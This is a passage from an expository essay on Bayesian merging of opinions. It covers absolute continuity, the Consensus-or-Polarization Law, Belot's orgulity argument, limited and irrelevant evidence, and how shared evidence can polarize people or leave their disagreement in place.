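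Suppose Quinn gives an event a probability of 0.2 and Paula gives it zero. Paula's probability stays at zero whatever they observe. Under Blackwell and Dubins's assumptions, Quinn expects the evidence to reveal whether the event is true, and if it is, Quinn's probability will rise toward one. Quinn must therefore give a probability of at least 0.2 to their opinions ending up as far apart as possible.

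Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, conclude that assuming absolute continuity amounts to assuming merging. This objection is weak on its own, because a condition can be equivalent to a result and still be informative. We can check two stated priors for absolute continuity today, but we can't observe an infinite series of tosses to see whether opinions merge. The objection has force only if we have no independent reason to think the condition holds.

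In the framework that Savage preferred, absolute continuity is not even sufficient for merging. His postulates allow probabilities that are not countably additive, and Pomatto and colleagues show that two people with such probabilities can satisfy the condition and still disagree forever. Suppose Q and R give the same probability to every finite history but differ about some infinite ones, and a third opinion, P, is their average. Q and R are both absolutely continuous with respect to P. But finite data can never favor Q over R, so P never merges with either. Countable additivity excludes such cases because it makes the probabilities of finite histories determine all the rest.

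Null sets can also match in part. Nielsen and Stewart use a standard theorem of measure theory to split one person's opinion into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's and a part that is mutually singular with it. For Quinn this gives

Q = δQᵃ + (1 − δ)Qˢ,

where Qᵃ is the part compatible with Paula, Qˢ is the singular part, and δ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose that the evidence is complete and that Paula considers possible every finite piece of evidence that Quinn does. Their Consensus-or-Polarization Law then states that Quinn gives probability δ to merging with Paula and probability 1 − δ to the distance between them going to 1.

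To see why, suppose a biased coin decides whether the history comes from Qᵃ or from Qˢ. With probability δ it comes from Qᵃ, and by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem the two agents' opinions will merge. Otherwise it comes from Qˢ, and something happens to which Paula gives probability zero, both at the start and at every later stage.

An exercise in QuantEcon's lecture illustrates the law with two people who disagree about a coin's bias. The first thinks it could equally well be any number between 0 and 1, and the second thinks it could equally well be any number between 0 and ½. For the first person δ is ½, so that person gives merging an even chance, while the second is certain of it. The distance between their opinions always equals the probability that the first person gives to a bias above ½, so it starts at 0.5. QuantEcon simulated 40 coins with biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. After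 3,000 tosses, the distance was within 0.004 of 0 for every coin with a bias below ½ and within 0.004 of 1 for every other coin.

The law excludes moderate outcomes, so Quinn cannot coherently give positive probability to the distance settling at 0.6 or swinging back and forth forever. Nielsen and Stewart relaxed absolute continuity only for events that no finite amount of evidence could settle, and agreement was still no longer guaranteed. They suspect that the classic theorem is an artifact of a strong assumption that nobody has properly justified.

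The same detail limits what the law shows about ordinary disputes. Total variation distance measures only the largest disagreement, which may be about something nobody could ever check. The two people who differ over whether the long-run share of heads is a fraction count as polarized under the law, but after enough tosses they would offer almost the same odds on anything the next thousand tosses could settle.

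### Priors drawn at random

Miller and Sanchirico argue that an optimist who gives up on merging and hopes only for weak merging, which requires agreement only about the near future, still relies on special assumptions. They prove that two priors drawn at random almost surely fail to merge even weakly.

The theorem needs a sense in which someone could draw a prior at random. Miller and Sanchirico start from the fact that a prior over sequences of tosses amounts to a list of forecasts, one for each finite history, giving the probability of heads on the next toss. Any way of filling in the list gives exactly one prior. To draw a prior at random is to draw the forecasts at random. The statistician David Freedman had studied the case in which each forecast is an independent draw from all the numbers between 0 and 1. Miller and Sanchirico allow many other ways of drawing them, so long as the forecasts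 along almost every history meet at least one of two conditions:

- They have "no asymptotic point mass". Roughly, however long the history gets, there are always later points at which the draw does not concentrate on any one value. In symbols, if zₙ is the forecast after n tosses, the largest chance that zₙ falls within ε of any single number has a lower limit as n grows, and this limit must go to zero as ε does.
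- They are "mixing", and their variance does not go to zero. Forecasts far apart in the history are then nearly independent of each other, and the draws stay spread out.

In one population that meets the first condition, each person is certain of some bias, and all biases are equally common. Two people drawn from it are almost surely certain of different biases, and neither will ever change their mind. In another population, which meets only the second condition, each person gives heads a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3 after every history, as if they had flipped a separate fair coin to decide. Two such people will agree about half the time but differ by 1/3 on infinitely many tosses.

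The proof considers one history at a time. Along a fixed history, one person's forecasts are a fixed series of numbers, and the other's random forecasts would have to converge to it. Either condition makes the chance of that zero. But there are uncountably many histories, so a zero chance on each one does not rule out merging on some large set of them. Miller and Sanchirico solve this by averaging over priors and histories together, which can be done in either order. With probability one, both people drawn give probability zero to their forecasts ever converging, and their opinions are mutually singular. Miller and Sanchirico conclude that the assumptions behind merging theorems are the perverse case, even though economists present them as harmless regularity conditions.

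### What inquirers have in common

A natural complaint is that nobody draws a prior at random, and Miller and Sanchirico's own conditions support it. In a population of people like the skeptic and the optimist, who start with different views of a coin but all learn from the share of heads, forecasts bunch together around the observed share after a long history. The draws then concentrate on one value and their variance goes to zero, so this population meets neither condition. The theorem covers only populations whose forecasts stay spread out after a long shared history. That comes close to assuming that evidence does not bring people together, so the charge that Miller and Sanchirico bring against absolute continuity also applies to their own theorem.

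Real people's priors are also special because they are simple enough to work with. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) argue that probabilities a computer could calculate are a good model of realistic reasoners' opinions. Computer programs can be listed, so computable priors can be too, and Miller and Sanchirico's result implies that a random draw will almost surely miss all of them. Miller and Sanchirico's theorem is therefore about priors that nobody could write down.

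This weakens the theorem as a prediction about inquirers, but it does not restore the optimistic view. The person certain of 30 percent heads and the person certain of 75 percent both have very simple computable priors. *Testing for Priors* describes a principled way to choose a prior for someone unsure which one best represents their beliefs, and proves that the resulting priors merge well. But those priors are alternative descriptions of one person's opinions, and a second person's prior may be incompatible with all of them. Miller and Sanchirico wanted economists to look for substantive restrictions on beliefs, based on how people think and ideally on experiments. Anyone who says that inquirers' priors are special still has to say what those restrictions are.

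The most promising answer is that inquirers often share a statistical model. The skeptic and the optimist do, which is partly why their null sets match. Nielsen and Stewart allow that scientific communities may often endorse models similar enough for this answer to work, but they say the claim needs empirical support. The claim is most plausible for the randomized experiments that Savage had in mind, and less so where people have to choose a model by judgment.

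Even people with the same model can have different null sets. Suppose one researcher gives probability one half to a drug having exactly no effect and spreads the other half over all sizes of effect, while a colleague spreads all her probability over the sizes of effect. By the Consensus-or-Polarization Law, the researcher gives merging only an even chance. If the drug does nothing, he will become nearly certain of that and she will still give it probability zero, but their forecasts for the next patients will converge. So a shared model does much to secure agreement on forecasts, less to secure agreement on the hypothesis, and nothing to secure truth. QuantEcon describes a case in which the real process lies outside the model, and an observer who relies on the model settles on the closest available hypothesis and keeps making wrong forecasts.

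The philosopher of science John Earman, who was skeptical of the enthusiasm about merging, raised the possibility in 1992 that "decisions on zero priors help to define scientific communities". An account of scientific inference should then deal with one community at a time. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this verges on begging the question, because defining a community as a group whose null sets match doesn't tell us whether the members of real research communities have matching null sets.

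They are right about that, but Earman's suggestion is more useful as a way to limit the optimistic view to agreement within a community. It is hard, though, to tell who belongs to one. People cannot state their opinions about every infinite history, and we cannot infer those opinions from their bets, because no one can settle a bet on an event that takes infinitely many observations to decide. The communities would also have odd boundaries. The believer and the doubter, who start at 0.99 and 0.01, would share a community, but the skeptic and the observer who knows the coin's exact bias would not, even though they soon give nearly the same odds on the next toss.

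Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, makes clearer what members of such a community would share. Given a person's prior, an infinite sequence counts as algorithmically random if it has all the large-scale regularities that the prior leads the person to expect and that a computer program could define. For someone certain that a coin is fair, one such regularity is that half the tosses land heads in the long run. Zaffora Blando proves that, for two people with computable priors, if every sequence that is random relative to the first person's prior is also random relative to the second's, the first person is certain that their opinions will merge. This holds for all but one of the main definitions of randomness. A community would then be a group of people who expect the same broad regularities in nature.

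The agreement Zaffora Blando requires is easier to recognize in real inquirers than a match between null sets, but it is no easier to satisfy. She proves her result by showing that this agreement implies absolute continuity, so anyone who meets her condition already meets Blackwell and Dubins's.

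## What a guarantee with probability one is worth

If two people belong to the same community, their null sets match and each is certain that they will merge, but that certainty comes from their own probabilities. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, reports that the philosopher Clark Glymour in 1980 and Earman in 1992 both played down convergence theorems for this reason. The theorems guarantee that a Bayesian assigns probability zero to her opinions failing to reach the truth, but they may still fail to reach it.

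The skeptic and the optimist each treat the coin as having a fixed bias, so each is certain that the share of heads will settle at some value. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, point out that people with such priors stay certain of this whatever they observe, even on histories where the share never settles. Suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails 9 times, heads 90 times, tails 900 times and so on, with each run nine times as long as everything before it. The share of heads then swings between about 0.09 and 0.91 forever. After 10,000 tosses, the skeptic and the optimist both give heads on the next toss a probability of about 0.91, and the next 90,000 tosses all land tails. The total variation distance between their probabilities still goes to zero on this history, so they come to agree about everything while both remain certain, falsely, that the share will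 settle.

*Pride and Probability* (Zaffora Blando 2024) cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms's answer to the complaint. If someone asks a Bayesian why she believes that the actual history lies outside the null set on which her opinions fail, Skyrms replies that the probability in question is her own degree of belief, so she already believes it. Zaffora Blando takes the theorem to exclude one kind of skeptic, who accepts the laws of probability but doubts that she can learn from experience. That is a real result, but it gives nobody else a reason to share the Bayesian's confidence.

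### When a set of histories counts as large

Belot takes the complaint further by arguing that a Bayesian can ignore nearly all possible histories, in a topological sense of "nearly all" that does not depend on anyone's prior. Topology is the branch of mathematics that deals with closeness and limits.

Topologists call a set of coin-toss histories nowhere dense if any finite run of tosses could continue in a way that rules the set out. The histories with no heads after toss 100 form such a set, because any run could continue with a head after toss 100. A meagre set is a combination of nowhere dense sets from a list, which may be endless. The histories with only finitely many heads form a meagre set, because each of them has no heads after toss n for some n. A set is large if everything outside it is meagre, so the histories in which heads keep coming up forever form a large set.

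The Banach–Mazur game illustrates the same distinction. Two players build an infinite history of coin tosses by taking turns adding finite runs of any length. A set of histories is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always keeps the finished history out of it. For example, the second player can avoid the set of histories with finitely many heads by adding a head on every turn.

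Someone who thinks the coin is fair would also expect heads to keep coming up. But the second player can just as easily stop the share of heads from settling at one half by adding enough heads on each turn to push it above 0.6. The set of histories with a long-run share of one half is therefore meagre, even though this person gives it probability one.

### Belot's argument

Belot considers questions that no finite run of observations can settle. Suppose an inspector watches a coin-tossing machine and wants to know whether heads will eventually stop for good. She gives probability one half to the machine being sound, in which case it tosses fairly forever. Otherwise it is faulty and tosses fairly until it jams permanently on tails, with an even chance of jamming before each toss.

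If toss 10 lands heads, a faulty machine would have to have escaped jamming ten times, so her probability that heads will stop falls to about 0.001. Eleven tails in a row then raise it to 0.57, and a head on toss 22 cuts it to about one in four million. However long she watches, enough tails would take her probability above one half and a single head would bring it back down. Belot calls a prior with this property open-minded about the question. His argument has four steps:

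1. Some histories defeat the inspector. Suppose heads come up on tosses 1, 4, 10, 22, 46 and so on, with tails in between. Each run of tails is just long enough to take her probability above one half before the next head brings it down. Heads never stop, but she never settles on that answer.
2. These histories form a large set. In the Banach–Mazur game, the second player can force one by adding, on every turn, enough tails to take her above one half and then a head.
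3. She gives this large set probability zero. The evidence is complete, so by the convergence theorem she is certain that her probability will go to one if heads stop and to zero if they do not.
4. She therefore cannot coherently hold that her prior is the best she can find for a hard problem and that it still has some chance of failing.

Belot objects to the inspector's certainty that she will succeed, which makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory". He does not blame her for failing, since any method, Bayesian or not, that never reaches a final answer on finite evidence fails on a large set of histories here. A different prior would not help, because every prior fails on infinitely many histories for a question like this, and repairing some failures creates others.

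A Bayesian might instead forbid open-minded priors for such questions. Belot replies with a case that affects every prior, in which a forecaster announces each day the probability of snow the next day. Bayesian forecasters are certain that in the long run their average forecast will match the share of snowy days, both among the days when they gave snow at least an even chance and among the rest. But the match would fail if it snowed on exactly the days when the forecast was below one half. Belot shows that for every Bayesian forecaster, the weather histories on which the match fails form a large set.

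A similar argument applies to agreement. Suppose the inspector's colleague differs from her only in starting with a probability of 0.99 that the machine is faulty. They assign probability zero to the same events, so both are certain that their opinions will merge. But their opinions do not merge on the history in step 1. Seven tails after the head on toss 10, she gives a probability of 0.08 to heads stopping and he gives 0.89. Every later run of tails opens a gap of about that size, and every head almost closes it. The second player can force this failure too, so two people can both be certain of merging and still fail to merge on a large set of histories.

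### Whether large sets deserve any probability

Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Rafael Stern rejected Belot's argument in 2018. According to Nielsen and Stewart's *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, the five read it as requiring that nobody give probability one to a meagre set, and they showed that such requirements have unacceptable consequences. One is that nobody could be certain that a coin is fair. Gong and colleagues report that the 2018 paper also showed that the histories in which the share of heads keeps returning as close as you like to both 0 and 1 form a large set, although hardly anyone would expect a real coin to behave that way.

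Nielsen and Stewart agree that the requirement is too strong, but they think Belot needs only the weaker claim that it should sometimes be reasonable to give a large set of failures positive probability, which Bayesianism never allows. They compare this with de Finetti's argument about a lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Under countable additivity, nobody can consider this lottery fair, because equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity and zeros would add up to zero. De Finetti thought only that a rational person could consider it fair, not that anyone had to.

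Even the weaker version requires a reason to think that topological size bears on rational confidence. Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, denies that it does, because topology is a theory of closeness and limits while probability is a theory of rational belief. Nielsen and Stewart have some sympathy with this reply, and it is probably the best one, but it does not answer Glymour's and Earman's complaint. That complaint requires no measure of size, since a single possible history on which a person fails is enough to show that her confidence does not guarantee success.

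Zaffora Blando shows that Belot's objection does not apply to many questions, even by his own standard. Suppose a person gives every finite run of tosses a positive probability. She reaches the truth on a large set of histories if some finite run could prove that the answer to her question is yes, as with whether heads will ever come up twice in a row, or if some finite run could prove that the answer is no. The objection begins to apply with more complicated questions, such as whether heads will eventually stop coming up.

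### The price of modesty

Elga (2016) replies in *Bayesian Humility* that Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who do not require countable additivity. The convergence theorem assumes countable additivity, and without it a person can coherently doubt that she will reach the truth. Nielsen and Stewart extend the reply by proving that, whatever probabilities someone gives to finite runs of tosses, some finitely additive opinion matches those probabilities and also gives probability one to every large set.

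Gong and colleagues deny that such opinions are modest. A person who gives probability one to every large set must be certain that the share of heads will swing between values near 0 and values near 1 forever, and no run of tosses could change her mind. In Elga's example, the question is whether the long-run share of heads will be exactly 0.9, and the person is certain in advance that she will end up convinced of the wrong answer. Yet once she is convinced, she will make the same decisions as someone who has learned the truth, so her earlier doubt does not affect what she does.

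Without countable additivity, matching null sets do not ensure that opinions merge. A person who accepts Elga's solution therefore also gives up the theorem that led her to expect agreement.

Huttegger keeps countable additivity and instead questions the infinite histories, which nobody ever observes. Every finite run of tosses that begins a history on which the inspector fails also begins one on which she succeeds, so no evidence could tell her which kind she is observing. She can also replace her question with one that finite evidence will settle, such as whether any heads come up between toss 1,000 and toss 1,000,000. Huttegger makes this precise with a construction of Andrey Kolmogorov's, which treats two sets of histories as the same if they differ only by a set of probability zero. The set of histories on which she fails is then the same as the empty set, so convergence holds without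 exception.

But the inspector's own prior determines which differences have probability zero and how good a substitute the finite question is. Someone with different null sets would get a different construction, as Huttegger acknowledges. The reply makes her confidence easier to understand, but it gives an outsider no reason to share it. In a later paper, *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), Huttegger grants that some hypotheses may lie beyond the reach of any finite investigation and that standard probability theory cannot adequately express this. He proposes using a nonstandard theory of probability instead.

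### Agreement with each other but not with the chances

The complaint would not apply to a guarantee whose "probability one" came from the real chances instead of from somebody's prior. Freedman proved such a guarantee for coins in 1963. If a person's prior gives positive probability to every range of biases, however narrow, then whatever the true bias is, there is a chance of one that their opinion will concentrate more and more tightly around it. Belot points out that this does not carry over to processes with infinitely many possible outcomes, where a person's opinion can concentrate on the wrong chances even if their prior is just as open-minded.

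Even for coins, the guarantee covers the bias but not the whole future. When the skeptic and the optimist watch the 65 percent coin, QuantEcon gives the distance between their opinions as roughly 5.85 divided by the square root of the number of tosses, or about 0.06 after 10,000 tosses. But each of them stays at a distance of 1 from the true chances, as the skeptic did from the observer who knew the exact bias.

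The difference affects forecasts that cover many more tosses than have been observed. After 10,000 tosses, the skeptic and the optimist both expect the share of heads in the next million to lie between about 0.64 and 0.66. Someone who knew the coin's bias would expect it to lie within about 0.001 of 0.65. So the skeptic and the optimist can agree closely with each other and still know less about the distant future than someone who knew the bias.

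Merging with the chances requires a prior that gives the true bias positive probability, and no prior can do this for every bias. But a person might hope to add the true hypothesis later, when somebody thinks of it. Sterkenburg and de Heide show, in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, that a proposal by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn for adding hypotheses during learning loses the guarantee of merging with the true hypothesis. They offer a revision that keeps a version of that guarantee.

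### What an onlooker should expect

Suppose Rosa is deciding whether to expect Paula and Quinn to agree. She has to use her own probabilities, not theirs. If Quinn's probabilities are absolutely continuous with respect to Paula's, Quinn is certain that the two will merge, and so gives probability zero to the histories on which they don't. If Rosa gives probability zero to every event to which Quinn gives probability zero, she must also be certain that they will merge.

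More often, Rosa will suspect that Quinn has ruled out something real. She can then split her opinion as Nielsen and Stewart split Quinn's. If the part that is compatible with Quinn's opinion has weight 0.9, she should give merging a probability of at least 0.9. The theorem doesn't settle whether Paula and Quinn merge in the other tenth, but they might, as the skeptic and the optimist did on histories that both had ruled out.

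Quinn can use the same method on a statistical model that seems useful but may be wrong. If Quinn gives probability 0.1 to the truth lying outside the model, the model supports a probability of at least 0.9 for merging, but not certainty. Countable additivity allows this kind of modesty. Belot could answer that Quinn's full opinion, doubts included, can still fail in ways to which Quinn must give probability zero.

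## Whether the evidence bears on the question

Even if Quinn is right to expect merging, the theorem covers only opinions about what the evidence stream will contain. People usually collect evidence to answer some other question, such as whether a drug works or who committed a crime. Two people can come to agree about everything they will observe and still disagree about the question they set out to answer.

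Nielsen and Stewart rule this out by assuming complete evidence. Each stage of learning divides the possible histories into finer groups than the last, and the observers learn which group contains the actual history. The evidence is complete if every event on which the observers have opinions can be built from these groups by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. If the evidence is a sequence of coin tosses, "heads will come up infinitely often" can be built this way, but "the coin's first owner was left-handed" cannot, because no pattern of heads and tails is equivalent to it.

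When the evidence is incomplete, a person who conditionalizes still almost surely converges to some probability in the long run, but that probability can depend on their prior.

### Evidence that is irrelevant or limited

Suppose Paula gives a probability of 0.9 to the coin's first owner having been left-handed, and Quinn gives it 0.1. Both think that the coin is fair and that the owner's handedness makes no difference to how it lands, so they always make identical forecasts of the tosses. Each result is equally probable whether or not the owner was left-handed, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and neither opinion changes. For events that involve only the tosses, the total variation distance between their probabilities is 0 from the start. If we include events that involve the owner, the distance is 0.8 and stays 0.8 however many tosses they see. They already give probability zero to the same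 events, so absolute continuity is not enough to remove the disagreement.

Irrelevant evidence can even create a new disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart borrow an example from work on dilation, a similar effect within one person's opinion. There is a match if the owner was left-handed and the next toss lands heads, or if the owner was right-handed and it lands tails. Before the toss, Paula and Quinn both give a match a probability of 0.5, but only because neither knows how the coin will land. If it lands heads, there is a match only if the owner was left-handed, so Paula moves to 0.9 and Quinn to 0.1. If it lands tails, Paula moves to 0.1 and Quinn to 0.9. They can know in advance that either result will put them 0.8 apart.

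Other evidence is relevant but limited. Suppose that everything anyone could ever find out is three times as probable if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. Someone who starts at 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96. Someone who starts at 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 3, or 0.25. Both have moved toward the hypothesis, but they are still 0.71 apart, and no evidence remains to bring them closer. Raising the second person to 0.96 would take a likelihood ratio of 243 rather than 3.

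Limits like this occur in nature. *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (Sober and Steel 2013) considers a population of fixed size in which, at each moment, one random individual copies itself and one random individual dies. Without mutation, the share with some trait drifts until all or none have it, and then stays fixed. The chance that all end up with the trait equals the share that had it at the start. Suppose biologists find, after a very long time, that every living member has the trait. That finding is three times as probable if three quarters of the ancestors had the trait as if one quarter did. Examining more living members adds no further evidence about the ancestors, because they all have the trait.

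The limit depends on the process. If the trait gives its carriers an advantage, they probably would have taken over from almost any starting point, so the finding is weaker evidence about the past. In a population of 100 where carriers are 5 percent more likely to reproduce, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.4. With a disadvantage of the same size, it rises to about 16. Sober and Steel connect this to Darwin's remark that useful traits are poor guides to ancestry. For example, whales and fish both have fins because fins help any animal that swims.

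If mutation can always reintroduce a lost trait, a population's present state eventually carries almost no information about its distant past. Sober and Steel also explain a more general limit, the Data Processing Inequality. When a distant cause affects the present only through some intermediate state, the present carries no more information about the cause than the intermediate state does. Several independent lines of descent can make up for the loss, since each preserves separate evidence about a common ancestor.

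An endless stream of evidence can also provide only a limited amount of information in total. In the earlier example of endless measurements, suppose that the m-th bell curve is centered on 2/m if a hypothesis is true and on 0 if it is false. Every measurement helps, but later ones help less and less. If the hypothesis is true, the median likelihood ratio for the whole series is 27. At that ratio, people who initially gave the hypothesis probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 end at 0.996 and 0.75.

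Kakutani's theorem, which we used earlier to compare two people, explains this result when we apply it to two hypotheses. A stream of evidence settles a question only if the rival answers give mutually singular probabilities for the stream. The same property that prevents two people's opinions from merging allows evidence to decide between two hypotheses.

### Comparisons with what did not happen

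Many questions are about what difference something made, and answering them requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland 1986) gives the example of a fourth grader who could spend a year on either a new arithmetic program or the standard one. The effect of the new program on this child is the child's year-end test score with the new program minus the score with the standard one. We can observe either score but never both, so we can never observe the effect. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

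Scientists often get around the problem by assuming that a thing would behave now as it behaved before. When someone flicks a switch and a light comes on, we assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment earlier. The assumption would be much less convincing if the light had been flickering by itself. Statisticians instead estimate an average effect by teaching the new program to some children and the standard one to others. Holland points out that both solutions rest on untestable assumptions.

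The average effect also leaves open how many children the new program harms. Suppose an enormous randomized trial finds that 60 percent of children pass the test with the new program and 40 percent pass with the standard one. Paula and Quinn both accept that the new program raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points. Paula thinks it harms nobody. On her view, 40 percent of children would pass with either program, 20 percent would pass only with the new one, and the rest would fail with both. Quinn thinks the programs suit different kinds of children, so that 60 percent would pass only with the new program and 40 percent only with the standard one.

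Paula and Quinn predict the same results for this trial and every repetition of it, but they disagree about whether the new program made the difference for Maya, who took it and passed. Paula thinks the probability that it did is one third, because she believes 20 of every 60 children who pass with the new program would otherwise have failed. Quinn is certain that it did. Teaching Maya the standard program next year would not resolve the disagreement, because she would start that year already knowing arithmetic.

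When a choice is made only once, such as a country's decision to enter a particular war, there is no population to average over. Historians can observe what followed, but they need a causal model to say what would have followed the alternative. Two people with different models could agree about every observation, past and future, and disagree forever about whether the decision did more good than harm. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, mention a similar result about repeated games. Players may never learn how others would respond to moves that nobody makes, so they can keep different beliefs about those responses however long they play.

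### How the same news can push people apart

Paula and Quinn had no reason to move in opposite directions on whether the coin's first owner was left-handed, but Nielsen and Stewart give an example in which two reasonable people do. Two polling experts are forecasting an election with four candidates. Candidates 1 and 2 belong to one party, and candidates 3 and 4 to another. The experts then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their parties' primaries, which eliminates the other two.

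| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | First party wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert, before | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| First expert, after | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Second expert, before | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 7/12 |
| Second expert, after | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The first expert thinks the first party has chosen its weaker candidate and the second party its stronger one, and so lowers the first party's chance of winning from 5/12 to 1/3. The second expert thinks candidate 1 is the strongest of all four, and so raises the first party's chance from 7/12 to 2/3. This is polarization, in which two people's opinions move further apart after they learn the same thing.

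Nielsen and Stewart state exactly when it happens. Let A be the event in dispute and E the evidence, and suppose the first person starts with a probability for A no higher than the second person's. Neither starts at 0 or 1. Then E drives them apart in opposite directions exactly when

P₁(E given A) / P₁(E given not-A) < 1 < P₂(E given A) / P₂(E given not-A).

So the evidence must count against A for the person who already thinks A less likely, and in favor of A for the other. In the election, the two likelihood ratios are 0.7 and about 1.43. The same condition applies to any finite series of observations, since we can treat the series as one event.

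The gap between the believer's and the doubter's log-odds stayed constant in the urn example because both used the same likelihood ratios. The two polling experts use different ratios, even though both take the primary results to rule out candidates 2 and 4 and leave 1 and 3 in the race. "The first party wins" covers two candidates, so the probability of the results given that event depends on how an expert divides the party's chances between them. The experts' priors therefore affect how they interpret the evidence as well as the odds they start with.

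People can polarize on one question without moving further apart overall. The total variation distance between the experts is 1/3 both before and after the primaries. Nielsen and Stewart slightly change the first expert's priors to get an example in which this distance also grows, from 7/24 to 1/3.

These examples bear on a 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord and colleagues gave the same set of conflicting studies to people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime. Both sides came away with stronger views. One of those colleagues, Lee Ross, later wrote with Craig Anderson that this went against any normative strategy imaginable. The example of the polling experts shows that this claim was too strong. Whether the people in the experiment reasoned well still depends on what they believed beforehand about such studies.

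Polarization of this kind is also not a counterexample to the merging theorems, because both experts will learn who won the general election, and their disagreement will then end.

### Evidence that links two issues

Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that polarization can last forever, and on several issues at once. In the simplest example, two people want to know whether the liberal or the conservative policy is better on each of two issues, the economy and immigration. One person leans liberal and gives a probability of 3/8 to the liberal policy being better on both issues, 1/8 to the conservative policy being better on both, and 1/4 to each of the two mixed answers, which makes 5/8 for the liberal policy on each issue. The other person has the opposite leanings and gives the liberal policy 3/8 on each issue.

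They then learn that either the liberal policy is best on both issues or the conservative policy is. This evidence favors neither policy. Ruling out the mixed answers raises the first person's probability for the liberal policy from 5/8 to 3/4 on each issue and lowers the second person's from 3/8 to 1/4. Neither has misread the evidence, and they agree completely about how probable it is under each of the four possible answers.

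More evidence of the same kind would not bring their opinions back together. Danenberg considers people who choose among a finite list of possibilities, know how probable each observation is under each one, and receive an endless series of independent observations. Each person's opinion almost surely approaches their prior conditional on the set of possibilities that the evidence cannot distinguish from the truth. Here the set has two members, and the first person still gives them odds of 3 to 1 while the second gives them 1 to 3.

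For two issues, Danenberg works out which evidence can cause lasting polarization like this. The evidence must not rule out the highest or lowest answer on either issue, but it must rule out some combinations that include those answers. It must not point to high answers on both issues or to low answers on both, and it must not show that a high answer on one always goes with a low answer on the other. When each issue has only two possible answers, only evidence that the answers go together meets these conditions. Danenberg compares the need to leave both extremes open with balanced news coverage, which the tobacco industry used to prolong the controversy over smoking.

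Danenberg also proves limits on polarization. In the example, the two people diverge on each issue taken separately, but both become more confident that the liberal policy is best on both issues, one moving from 3/8 to 3/4 and the other from 1/8 to 1/4. A single observation can also drive people apart on some combinations, but Danenberg shows that an endless series of independent observations cannot drive them apart on every combination of high answers. The strictest form of polarization, in which one person's whole distribution moves down and the other's moves up, is impossible even after a single observation.

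### Endless signals whose meaning is uncertain

Danenberg's two people know exactly how reliable their evidence is, which real inquirers seldom do. Acemoglu and colleagues ask what happens when two people have a little doubt about this. The state of the world is either A or B, and everyone sees an endless series of signals, each marked a or b. In the standard version, which resembles Savage's urn, people know what share of the signals will match the state, say 75 percent. Everyone then becomes nearly certain of A if about 75 percent of the signals are a, and of B if about 25 percent are.

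Now suppose that people are unsure what share of signals will match the state, and that neither of them completely rules out any share. They think the order of the signals is irrelevant, so all they can learn from an endless series is the long-run share of a signals, which we can call r. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a person's final odds are

odds on A = (prior odds on A) × f_A(r) / f_B(r),

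where f_A(r) is the probability density that the person had given to a share of r if the state is A, and f_B(r) is the density if the state is B. Both densities are positive and finite, so the fraction is too. The endless series therefore amounts to one piece of limited evidence, and priors continue to matter.

More a signals are not always better evidence for A, and Acemoglu and colleagues give examples. A university president hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there make a candidate for promotion look good, and five look better, but 2,000 would make the president doubt that description of the journal. Similarly, radioactive residue at three sites in a country suggests a secret weapons program, but residue in every building suggests a faulty instrument.

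Very small doubts can have large effects. Suppose Paula initially gives A a probability of 1/3 and Quinn gives it 2/3. Paula is 99 percent sure that the share of matching signals is within half a percentage point of 75 percent, and Quinn is 99 percent sure it is within half a point of 77 percent. Each gives the remaining 1 percent to the possibility that the signals are uninformative, in which case any share is equally likely in either state.

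If 75 percent of the signals are a, Paula's odds on A rise by a factor of about 9,900 and she becomes nearly certain of A. Quinn had considered that share very unlikely in either state, so he concludes that the signals are uninformative and stays at 2/3. If the share is 77 percent, Quinn becomes nearly certain and Paula stays at 1/3. If it is 50 percent, both return to their initial probabilities. Whatever the share is, their probabilities end up at least about one third apart. Paula knows this in advance. She is about 99 percent sure that she will learn the truth and that Quinn will not, and Quinn expects the reverse.

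The result stays the same however small we make the 1 percent and the half-point margins, and however close we bring 75 and 77, as long as the two ranges do not overlap. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in every standard model, including those in which the two people expect the same share, there is some way to add vanishingly small doubt so that both become almost certain of a substantial lasting disagreement. This does not contradict Blackwell and Dubins, because Paula and Quinn give probability zero to the same events and their forecasts of future signals do merge. They disagree only about the state, which the signals do not settle.

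The theorem shows only that some small doubts have this effect. Acemoglu and colleagues find that whether a doubt does so depends largely on the tails of the distribution describing it, meaning how quickly the probability falls for shares far from the expected one. Suppose Paula expects 60 percent of signals to match the state, Quinn expects 80 percent, and both start at 0.5. The state is A, and 60 percent of the signals are a. Paula becomes nearly certain of A. Quinn is surprised, because the share is 20 points below what he expected under A, but it is 40 points above what he expected under B.

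If Quinn's doubt follows a normal distribution, the smaller surprise is about 400 times as probable as the larger one when the standard deviation is 10 points, and about 26 billion times as probable when it is 5. As his doubt shrinks, he becomes more certain of A and ends up agreeing with Paula. But if the probability falls only as the inverse square of the distance, a surprise twice as large is about a quarter as probable, however small his doubt is. His probability for A then ends at 0.8, while Paula's is close to 1.

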